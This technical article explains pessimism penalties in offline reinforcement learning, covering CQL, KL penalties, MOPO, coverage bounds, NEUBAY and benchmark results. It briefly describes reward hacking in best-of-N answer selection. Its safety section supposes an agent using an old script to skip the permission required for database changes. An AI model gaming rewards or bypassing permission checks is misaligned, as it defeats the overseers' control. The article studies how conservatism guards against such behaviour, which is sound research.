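# The performance cost of pessimism in reinforcement learning, and the pressure to relax it

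## What a pessimism penalty does and why it has a price

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical feedback which actions to take. Under pessimism, also called conservatism, the agent lowers its estimate of an action's value when it has little experience of that action. This protects it from actions that look good only because they have rarely been tried, but it also steers the agent away from rarely tried actions that are good. The performance cost of pessimism is what the agent loses by avoiding those good actions.

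### Rewards, policies and fixed data

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number the designers use to score the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The goal is to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A Q-value, written Q(s,a), estimates this total for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. If the agent has accurate Q-values for the best policy, it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

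Q-learning, the classic way to get these numbers, builds them out of one another. It moves each Q-value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action:

target for Q(s,a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

An error in one Q-value therefore becomes part of the target for another.

In the textbook setting, the agent gathers experience as it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed set of recorded experience. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real-life problems are of this kind, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. A hospital, for instance, has years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline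 Reinforcement Learning*. The records reflect the habits of whoever made the decisions, here the physicians. Their coverage of another policy is how well they sample the situations and actions that policy would visit. An action is out-of-distribution if the records rarely or never contain it in the situation at hand.

To do better than the physicians, the learned policy has to act in ways they usually did not, and the records contain the least information about those actions.

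### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, reduce the problem to a single decision. Each action has a true average reward, and each trial of it yields that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An action's estimated reward is the average over its recorded trials, so the typical error is 0.1 for an action with 100 trials and 1 for an action with one trial.

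Suppose there are ten actions, all truly worth zero, and the records contain nine of them 100 times each and the tenth once. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick the tenth about 44% of the time, and when it does, that estimate averages around 0.9. Each estimate alone is as likely to be too low as too high. Choosing the highest introduces the bias, because it selects the most overestimated action, and the largest errors occur where there are the fewest records. More records of the other nine actions would not help, since even an agent that knew their values exactly would pick the tenth half the time.

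Long sequences of decisions make this worse because the Q-learning target includes the maximum. A neural network assigns a Q-value to every action, including those absent from the records. If one of these values is too high, taking the maximum carries the error back to the preceding state and then to the one before. An online agent would soon try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard algorithm learned a simulated running task from fixed data. Its real performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

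The same thing happens when a language model writes many answers to a question and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks the best. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 78.9% and then fell to 71.2% at 512. More answers meant more chances to find an odd one that the reward model overrated. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the measured reward in ways its designers did not want.

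### Estimate minus uncertainty

The remedy is to choose the action with the highest value of

estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how strongly doubt counts against an action. At λ = 0 the rule is plain maximization. Statisticians would recognize the penalized score as a lower confidence bound, a floor below which the true value probably does not lie. Jin and colleagues note that it is a familiar exploration method with one sign flipped. Many online agents add a bonus for uncertainty so that they will try unfamiliar actions and learn from the result, whereas an offline agent learns nothing from trying and so subtracts the same quantity. In the ten-action case, a λ of 2 cuts the once-tried action's share of wins from 44% to under 3%.

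Now suppose the novel action might really be better. A familiar action has an estimated value of 0.60 with uncertainty 0.02, and a novel one has an estimated value of 0.75 with uncertainty 0.20. Their penalized scores are 0.60 − 0.02λ and 0.75 − 0.20λ, which are equal when λ is about 0.83. The agent takes the novel action if λ is below that value and the familiar one if it is above.

Suppose the familiar action is worth 0.60. Choosing it over the novel action loses 0.15 if the novel action is worth 0.75, and gains 0.30 if the novel action is worth 0.30. The records are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell which is true. If these were the only two possibilities, caution would do better on average whenever the probability that the novel action is worth 0.75 was below two thirds. The penalty weight takes the place of an estimate of that probability, and it is hard to set well.

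The loss also recurs. An agent free to experiment could try the novel action a few times, risking 0.30 on each trial, and, if the action proved better, collect the extra 0.15 every time after that. A purely offline agent forgoes the 0.15 every time and never learns whether the action is better. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, presents this as part of the design, describing a policy that avoids regions where the data are uninformative even if their true value might be high.

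*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a limit on this loss for the single-decision case. If every floor lies below the true value, the agent's shortfall against the best action is at most the gap between that action's true value and its floor. With λ = 1, the novel action's floor is 0.55, so if its true value is 0.75, the agent can lose at most 0.20 (the actual loss is 0.15). Uncertainty about inferior actions does not raise this limit, whereas a plain maximizer is exposed to the worst error among all of them. If the novel action is truly worth 0.30, the limit no longer applies, because the floor of 0.55 is above the true value, and λ would have to be at least 2.25 to bring it down far enough.

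Yu and colleagues applied the rule to their 512 answers. They measured uncertainty by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so that its prediction error was large on unusual ones. With a weight of 0.8 on this penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates rose from 71.2% to 81.0%. At a weight of 1.0, where selection ignored the reward model and took the most typical answer, accuracy was 79.8%. So most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers, but the reward model still held some useful information, and ignoring it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

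### Three places to put the penalty

Uncertainty is easy to calculate for a single decision with a table of counts, but much harder for a neural network choosing among millions of possible actions. The main methods therefore penalize different substitutes for uncertainty.

**On the Q-values.** Some methods train several Q-networks and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispenses with an uncertainty estimate. It adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

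loss = α · [ average of log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over recorded actions ] + ½ · average of (Q(s,a) − target)²

The last part is ordinary Q-learning, which fits each recorded Q-value to its target. In the bracket, the largest Q-value in each state dominates the log-sum-exp expression, so minimizing that expression pushes down whichever action currently looks best. The subtracted term pushes recorded actions back up. The net downward push on an action is proportional to its share of the total exp Q over all actions, minus its share of the records. For the two actions above, the exp Q shares are about 46% for the familiar one and 54% for the novel one. If the familiar action makes up 95% of the records and the novel one 5%, the novel action gets a downward push of 0.49α and the familiar one an equal upward push. Only the ordinary Q-learning term counteracts these pushes, and it does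 not act directly on actions absent from the records.

The upward push is meant to limit underestimation. Without it, a large enough α makes the learned Q-values lie below the true values for every action, which Levine and colleagues describe as too conservative. The push allows individual Q-values to be too high but still keeps the average value under the current policy below the true one. Kumar and colleagues also show that the α needed for this guarantee shrinks as records accumulate. On many benchmark tasks, their method achieved two to five times the return of its predecessors. Underestimation remained a problem, though, and later work is still reducing it. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) builds targets from several consecutive recorded steps, where CQL uses one. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy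 that produced the records and makes them less over-pessimistic.

**On distance from a reference policy.** A second approach leaves the Q-values alone and charges the agent for behaving differently from an earlier or trusted policy, the reference policy π_ref. The usual charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the new policy π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on actions the reference seldom takes. The agent maximizes

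average Q-value under π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where β is the penalty weight. For fixed Q-values this problem has an exact solution:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

with Z(s) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact version. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into β log Z(s) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the claimed solution. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π is the solution. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

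If the reference policy takes the familiar action 95% of the time and the novel one 5%, with Q-values of 0.60 and 0.75 as before, the formula gives the novel action a probability of about 6% at β = 1, 19% at β = 0.1, 51% at β = 0.05, and nearly 100% at β = 0.01. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for every positive β, however high its Q-value.

The KL penalty measures how far a policy departs from the one that produced the data, which can be a poor guide to uncertainty. Levine and colleagues give the example of data collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. Coverage is then excellent and no action is out-of-distribution, so an agent could safely settle on the best action in each state, but the penalty still keeps it close to random behaviour. The penalty can also be too weak. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-based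 methods can be too lax with some policies, which then hack the reward, and too strict with others that are merely far from the data.

**On a learned model of the world.** The third approach trains a network to predict what each action leads to, then trains the agent on those predictions. A policy trained this way will exploit the model's mistakes, for the same reason that a maximizer picks overrated actions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the reward r(s,a) during this training with r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a), where u estimates the model's error from the variance it predicts. If u bounds the error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the model never exceeds its score in the real world. In the paper's implementation u is a heuristic estimate, so this guarantee can fail where u underestimates the error.

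Of the three, this version lets the agent leave the data most readily. This is deliberate, because recorded behaviour is usually mediocre and the new task may differ from the recorded one. The penalty depends on how unreliable the model is at a given point, so the agent can go somewhere new if the model predicts well there. It can also take a few doubtful steps towards a large reward and be penalised only for those steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to physical robots.

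### The safety motive

Safety researchers also want pessimism because it can discourage harmful actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose that a software agent must ask permission before it changes a live database, but an old maintenance script would let it make the change without asking. If the reward counts only finished tasks, using the script may have a high estimated value, and the estimate may even be correct. But if nobody has vetted that route and the agent's records contain no use of it, the action is poorly supported, so the penalty that guards against statistical flukes also makes it less attractive. The designers did not have to think of the script in advance. This is the appeal of pessimism in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which starts from the observation that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment. *Golden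 Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) treats novelty itself as the warning sign and proves a safety guarantee on that basis, under its own assumptions. Because the penalty depends on unfamiliarity rather than harm, a workaround that appears often in the training data receives little or no penalty, while a harmless shortcut that nobody has tried is penalized as much as a dangerous one.

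## How far a pessimistic agent can improve on its data

A pessimistic agent can do much better than the people or programs that produced its data, if the data contain the parts of a better policy. If they don't, no offline method is guaranteed to find one. Theory makes both statements precise, and benchmark experiments show roughly how much the pessimism penalty reduces performance in practice.

### The coverage bound

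Jin and colleagues study pessimistic value iteration, a method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), and clips the result to the range of totals the task allows. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest penalized value, and that value is used to calculate values for the step before.

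Suppose Γ is large enough that the estimation error is at most Γ(s,a) for every state and action at once. (Jin and colleagues choose Γ so that this holds with high probability.) Then there is a limit on the learned policy's shortfall, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy π*:

shortfall ≤ 2 × the sum of Γ(s,a) along the path of π*

If chance affects the path, the sum is an average over the paths π* might take.

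No penalized value exceeds the true value, so the learned policy earns at least its penalized value. That penalized value is at least as high as the one the same calculation would give π*, because the agent took the maximum at every step. The calculation undervalues π* by at most 2Γ per step, because the estimate may be too low by up to Γ and the penalty deducts another Γ.

As with single decisions, uncertainty about inferior actions does not raise the limit. With a table of counts and predictable transitions, Γ is proportional to 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the step appears in the records. Quadrupling the records of the best path roughly halves the limit, but adding records of other paths does not change it, however many there are. The agent does not need to know in advance which path is best.

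If the records barely cover the best path, the upper limit on the shortfall can exceed the total reward available, and then it guarantees nothing. Part of the loss is unavoidable without new data, whether or not the method is pessimistic. Jin and colleagues also prove that for any offline method there is a problem and a dataset on which its shortfall is, on average, at least a fixed multiple of the uncertainty along the best path. The upper limit contains an extra factor that grows with the number of steps and the number of features that describe each state and action. A better method or a tighter proof may be able to reduce that factor.

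### Joining parts of different records

Suppose a delivery van drives from a depot to a junction and from there to a customer. Each drive along a road earns that road's true average reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The records contain 100 trips by the north road (worth 9) and then the river road (worth 2), and 100 trips by the south road (worth 3) and then the hill road (worth 8). Both kinds of trip average 11. None of these trips took the north road and then the hill road, which together are worth 17, and very probably none of them earned that much by luck.

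With 100 drives along each road, the typical error in its estimate is 0.1. If Γ is three times that, 0.3, and the estimates are exact, the hill road has a penalized value of 7.7 at the junction and the river road 1.7. At the depot, the north road then gets 9 − 0.3 + 7.7 = 16.4 and the south road 10.4. The agent drives north and then over the hill, and earns 17. If the estimates were wrong by up to 0.3 each, the bound would limit the shortfall to 2 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.2, so the agent would still earn at least 15.8. A program that copied the drivers, taking each road half the time, would average 11.

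Researchers call this stitching. It works because both kinds of trip pass through the same junction, so the agent can estimate the hill road's value regardless of how the drivers reached it. If the north and south roads led to different junctions, the agent couldn't combine parts of the two trips.

Suppose there is also a tunnel from the junction to the customer, worth 10, which one driver tried once. Its Γ is 3, so even an exact estimate gives it a penalized value of 7, below the hill road's 7.7. The agent therefore keeps to the hill road and loses 2 on every trip compared with the tunnel. The best route is now north and then through the tunnel, worth 19. The bound on the agent's shortfall from that route is 2 × (0.3 + 3) = 6.6, so the agent is guaranteed only 12.4.

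That figure understates how well the agent does, because the three-part argument holds for any policy, not just π*. The agent still has its guarantee of 15.8 relative to the north and hill roads. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general result of this kind: a fully pessimistic agent comes close to any policy that is both good and well covered by the data. It has no such guarantee for a policy the records do not cover. If there were also a motorway straight from the depot to the customer that nobody had driven, pessimistic value iteration would give it the lowest possible value, zero, however good it was.

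### Whether pessimism is the right rule

An agent with no penalty could also have joined the north and hill roads. The case for the penalty depends on what else such an agent might do, and Buckman and colleagues set it out for any decision in which the agent picks the option with the highest estimated value. The shortfall is at most the sum of two quantities:

- the smallest value, over all options, of (how much worse the option is than the best one) + (how far its estimate is too low)
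- the largest amount by which any estimate is too high

Underestimation causes little loss as long as the estimate for at least one good policy is fairly accurate, but overestimating a single policy can cause a large loss. A penalty increases the loss from underestimation and reduces the loss from overestimation, which helps overall when there are many policies and little data about most of them. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually like this, and that bad policies far outnumber good ones, so an overestimated policy is probably bad.

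Their penalty weight, α, runs from 0 for no pessimism to 1 for full pessimism, and they write that the best value generally lies between the two. Their guarantee, however, is strongest at α = 1, because raising α reduces the contribution of the most uncertain policy and adds only that of a good, better-known one. They presumably mean typical performance, which can be better with less caution than is best in the worst case.

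They are less favourable to methods that penalize distance from recorded behaviour. In their version, such a method becomes pure imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. The van would then average 11 again. An uncertainty penalty also works better on mixed records. If a few expert demonstrations are mixed with many random trials, an imitator learns mostly from the random trials, whereas an agent with an uncertainty penalty can still behave much like the expert.

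Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They consider a single choice among k actions, where the records contain n trials of each action (n may differ between actions), and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

average recorded reward + α/√n

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For any α within the usual width of a confidence interval in either direction, the rule's worst-case performance is provably nearly the best possible. The least-tried action determines that worst case. A pessimist loses by avoiding it when it is the best action, an optimist loses by choosing it when it is a poor one, and the two losses can be about equally large.

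Worst cases therefore cannot show which rule is best, and Xiao and colleagues show that comparing rules problem by problem cannot either. For any rule, there is a problem on which it loses many times more than some other rule with a reasonable worst case, and this ratio grows without limit as the number of records increases. The proof uses two problems with two actions each. Action 1 is better in the first problem, and action 2 is better in the second by the same margin. A rule that leans towards action 1 almost never errs in the first problem but errs more often in the second, and the reverse holds for a rule that leans towards action 2. No single rule can match the better of these two rules in both problems. The large ratio is less alarming than it may seem, because with many records all the losses in these two problems are tiny.

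Pessimism does well when the records contain many trials of at least one good action. Optimism does well when the records cover all the bad actions thoroughly and neglect the good ones, since a little-tried action is then likely to be good. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose chance decides which m of the k actions have plentiful records, and the rest have one trial each. The probability that pessimism has the better performance guarantee is at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. That is one half for two actions with one well recorded, but 99.6% for ten actions with five well recorded. In the paper's simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew. Skilled people choose good actions more often than chance would, so their records favour pessimism further. Records from novices, or from a period of bad practice, favour it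 less.

Xiao and colleagues do find one measure on which pessimism beats the neutral and optimistic rules. It divides each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the records. Pessimism is close to optimal on this measure, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the measure gives less weight to losses when the best action is poorly recorded, which is where pessimism loses most. Choosing it therefore means caring mainly about making good use of well-recorded actions. That is reasonable for a hospital that wants the best of its known treatments, but less so for a laboratory looking for a new one.

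### Learning without the penalty

Another option is to aim for the best average result over all the ways the world might be, given the records. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in an algorithm called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"). It trains 100 models of the environment on the same records. The models tend to agree where records are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so together they approximate a probability distribution over possible worlds. NEUBAY trains its policy to do well on average across these worlds, with no deduction for uncertainty, whereas a conservative method prepares for the worse ones. The policy also has a memory of everything that has happened in the current episode, so it can try an action, see the result and change course.

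Ni and colleagues first tested the idea on a choice between two actions, repeated 100 times per episode. Action 0 pays 1 half the time. The records contain only action 0, and the models disagreed about ten times as much over action 1 as over action 0. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always chose action 0. Without the penalty, it briefly tried action 1 and then settled on whichever action seemed better. The agent without the penalty did slightly worse than the conservative one when action 1 was worse than action 0, but much better when action 1 was better.

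The outcomes are unequal because the agent loses reward only during a few trials but benefits from a better action for the rest of the episode. If it tries action 1 ten times and then always identifies the better action, its total reward averages about 47 when action 1 is rewarded 20% of the time and about 80 when it is rewarded 80% of the time, compared with 50 for an agent that never tries it. But the agent has to be free to experiment once it is in use, and a failed trial has to do little harm. Pulling a lever ten times meets the second condition, but testing an unknown drug ten times may not. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties when safety is critical.

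On larger tasks, removing the penalty brings back the problem it was there to solve, which is overestimated Q-values. NEUBAY's remedy is to simulate much further ahead. After H simulated steps, the target for a Q-value is

the H simulated rewards, discounted + γ^H × the Q-value of the state reached

The last term is the most prone to overestimation, and its weight shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Most model-based methods keep simulations short because a model's small errors accumulate. NEUBAY limits these errors by normalizing signals inside the models. It also ends a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records.

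NEUBAY needed long simulations to perform well. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the simulations regularly ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues tightened the stopping rule to cut simulations off at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the records, performance fell to almost nothing on 16 datasets and the Q-values were far too high. NEUBAY still takes some account of uncertainty, because the stopping rule ends simulations that go beyond what the records support. Within those limits, it deducts nothing from an action's value for being unfamiliar.

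Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with conservative methods on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. On their scale, random behaviour scores roughly 0 and an expert scores roughly 100.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (running and hopping) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (manipulating objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
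| D4RL AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY's average score was below the comparison method's in all four groups, though only narrowly in the first. It set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. On one dataset from a mediocre two-legged walker, for example, it scored 106.4 against a previous best of 95.5.

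NEUBAY's results varied with the type of dataset, in a pattern that the averages hide and that fits the two-action test. On 11 datasets of low quality, such as those from random behaviour, it was among the best methods on 5 and did reasonably well on 10. On 7 datasets of medium quality with moderately broad coverage, it was among the best on 5. On the remaining 15, which had medium quality and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3. Conservative methods are strongest on this last kind of data, which contains decent behaviour and little else. A policy that stays close to that behaviour does fairly well, and the models have little data for predicting the results of anything different.

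Comparing NEUBAY with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. Ni and colleagues therefore also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which gives a cleaner measure of the effect of pessimism. On D4RL locomotion, a light penalty made almost no difference to the average score (79.8 against 80.1), while the heaviest they tried lowered it to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly worsened results on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets and barely affected results on those that contained expert behaviour. But on one dataset, medium-quality data from a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty weight varied by task. In the mazes, a penalty made NEUBAY worse, so its poor results there must have other causes, such as the difficulty of modelling the ant-like robot's contacts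 with the ground from narrow data.

This comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. They also tuned NEUBAY by testing it in the real task environment, as is usual on these benchmarks. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not do that, and might get lower scores than these from either kind of method.

### Several small steps in place of one

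NEUBAY changes how an agent values unfamiliar actions, but how the agent moves away from recorded behaviour also matters, even if the penalty stays. TD3+BC, a widely used offline method, trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values and penalises the squared distance between its actions and the recorded ones. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, call this a single step away from the data. They compare it with a chain of policies in which the first stays close to the recorded actions and each later policy stays close to the one before it. Only the last policy is used.

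A chain of steps can reach policies that a single step cannot reach with any penalty weight. Choi and colleagues prove this with an example in which an action has two coordinates. The ideal action is (0, 0), the recorded actions are at (1, 1), and errors in the second coordinate count twice as much. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step long enough to bring the first coordinate to 1/4 brings the second only to 1/7. Loosening the penalty on a single step moves the agent along a fixed curve that does not pass through (1/4, 1/9).

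On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, a very cautious single step averaged 62.6 points, and adding a second step of the same size raised this to 67.9, so strict caution had lost about five points, at least in that setting. A chain of four policies gained more. Choi and colleagues varied the sum of the step sizes and grouped the results into three ranges. The single step did best in the lowest range, averaging 66.6, and the chain of four did best in the middle range, averaging 79.9. In that middle range the single step averaged only 41.9, because it had moved to actions whose Q-values were unreliable.

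The 13-point gap between 66.6 and 79.9 probably overstates what the single step misses. Both figures are averages over a range of settings, and the shortest range includes some very conservative ones that pull the single step's average below its peak. Choi and colleagues also chose the boundaries between ranges after seeing the results. Comparing policies within the chain avoids these problems. In the middle range, the last of the four policies scored 9.1 points more than the first, although both came from the same training run with the same Q-values. This advantage disappeared at longer distances.

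The moving anchor does not appear to explain the gain. In a control experiment, keeping every later policy close to the first one, instead of to its immediate predecessor, gave a slightly better average result, by 0.7 points. Another possible explanation is that the first policy in the chain also chooses the actions used in the Q-learning targets. Because it takes a short step, it stays closer to the recorded actions than the single-step policy does, while the last policy goes further from them. The agent might then be more cautious when estimating values than when acting on them, although Choi and colleagues have not shown that the resulting Q-values are more accurate.

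### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimistic agents often score well without learning from their rewards. A high score in the experiments described so far is therefore not enough to show that the agent learned from its rewards. They took standard datasets, replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and trained agents with five offline methods in about 16,000 runs. On many datasets, the agents with wrong rewards did better than the policy that produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

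The clearest example is the one-legged hopper, which must move forward without falling in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. In one medium-quality dataset, the recorded episodes averaged 457 steps before a fall, and a policy that imitated them lasted 541. A policy trained with ATAC, a pessimistic method, lasted 808 steps when the rewards were the true ones and between 998 and 1,000 when they were zero, random or negated.

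For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the moments of falling from the records. These deletions do not explain the result, since ATAC with true rewards and the same deletions lasted 840 steps. The researchers also chose each method's degree of pessimism by its true score, separately for each kind of wrong reward. The tuning therefore used some information about the real task, though only to choose among at most four settings.

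Li and colleagues call the cause a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent gives low value to any path that leaves the data, even many steps later. In the hopper data, the recording stops when the robot falls, so an agent must stay upright to remain within the data for as long as possible, whatever the rewards are. Imitation does not have this effect, because an imitator copies each action without regard to where it leads. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the problem of maximizing the rewards it was given while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the agent will perform well almost regardless of the rewards.

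The effect disappears when an agent can stay within the data in many ways. Episodes of halfcheetah, a running task, always last 1,000 steps, so surviving to the end does not indicate that the robot ran well. Agents trained on this task with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Agents trained on datasets that mixed several policies also needed accurate rewards, because some ways to survive were much worse than others. Broad coverage gives the agent more behaviours to choose from, so a wrong reward can more easily lead it to a bad one. The coverage bound does not show this drawback because it assumes correct rewards.

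On some hopper and walker tasks, a pessimistic method gets part of its benchmark score from the way the recordings end. Hopper and walker tasks make up 8 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets on which Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY, and 6 of the 9 that Choi and colleagues used. This may be why a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on the medium-quality hopper data, where Li and colleagues found returns almost proportional to episode length. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to show how much it learns from the rewards and how much it gains by staying within the data.

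The survival instinct is useful for safety. If the records contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states, then a pessimistic agent will very probably remain safe even if its reward contains mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of simulated navigation tasks by deleting every unsafe step from the records and then training two ordinary pessimistic methods. The results were comparable overall to those of specialized safety methods, which had the full data and a stated limit on unsafe behaviour. The exceptions were mainly tasks that involve moving in a circle. In one of these, ATAC scored 4.45 for unsafe behaviour (lower is better), against 1.05 for the best specialized method.

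The same property makes a pessimistic agent hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels will not easily remove a social bias in the records. Suppose a bank trains an agent on its past lending decisions, which include almost no loans to people from one district. The bank could raise the reward for repaid loans in that district, but the new reward would apply only to the few such loans on record. A strong enough penalty on poorly supported actions would still keep the agent from lending there. To change the agent's behaviour, the bank would have to weaken the penalty, make some loans in the district, or obtain records from a lender that had.

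## Why the penalty weight is hard to set

If the bank weakens the penalty, it has to decide by how much. Depending on the starting weight, halving it can change almost nothing or turn an agent that rarely takes an unfamiliar action into one that nearly always does. The weights at which behavior changes this sharply depend on the data, and the most direct way to find them is to try several policies on real borrowers, which the bank was using offline training to avoid.

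### How a small change can have a large effect

Suppose a reference policy takes a certain action once in every thousand decisions, and the action's Q-value is 1 higher than that of every alternative. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best new policy multiplies the odds of taking the action by exp(1/β), which gives these probabilities:

| β | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
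| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Halving the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability by less than half a percentage point, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 83 points. Someone who tried only 1 and 0.5 might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The action's probability passes 50% when β equals its advantage divided by the natural logarithm of the odds against it under the reference policy, here 1/ln 999. For an action that the reference policy takes once in 20 decisions, this happens at β = 0.34, and for a one-in-a-million action at 0.072. The change is also more abrupt for rarer actions. To raise the probability from 10% to 90%, β has to fall by about 85% for the one-in-20 action, about half for the one-in-a-thousand action, and just over a quarter for the one-in-a-million action. The weight therefore has to be set most precisely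 for the rarest actions, which have the least data.

The penalty weight β affects the policy only through the ratio of the advantage to β. If the designers double every reward, they have to double β to get the same behaviour, so a weight of 0.2 has different effects on different tasks. Errors in the Q-values also change the effect of a given weight. At β = 0.2, an action with a true advantage of 1 has a probability of 13%, but if the Q-network overestimates that advantage by 1, the probability rises to 96%. A good setting therefore depends on the size of these errors, which the designers don't know.

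Long tasks can amplify the difference. If a task requires such an action five times in a row, with the same probability each time, the agent completes all five about 80% of the time at β = 0.1, but only about 4 times in 100,000 at β = 0.2.

### Sweeps on simulated robots

A real task involves many actions with different thresholds, so an agent's total score usually changes more gradually than the probability of any one action, though it can still change a lot. In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained TD3+BC, which penalizes squared distance from the recorded actions, on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. They used nine penalty weights, from the standard 1 down to 0.005. As the weight fell, the policies moved steadily further from the data. Scores improved at first and then declined, and the weakest penalties often led to collapse.

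The weight at which this happened seems to have varied about tenfold. Liu and colleagues left the most extreme results out of one chart to keep its scale readable. They omitted only the weight of 0.005 for the six datasets without expert behaviour, but 0.05 and everything below it for four of the six with expert behaviour. This makes sense if the expert records cover a narrower range of actions, since a policy would then choose actions outside the data sooner.

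Using the same penalty weight for every dataset can reduce performance. The original TD3+BC, which does this, averaged 63.1 on the six datasets without expert behaviour. A successor, ReBRAC, averaged 79.4 with a looser penalty and settings tuned for each dataset. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks and larger batches, so the penalty weight may explain only part of the gain.

To avoid this tuning, Liu and colleagues made the reference policy slowly follow the learned policy, so the penalty allows the agent to move further from the data over time. Their method averaged 83.2 on the same six datasets. But someone still has to choose how fast the reference policy moves. When it moved too fast, the agent drifted too far from the data and its score fell, and when it moved too slowly, learning slowed down.

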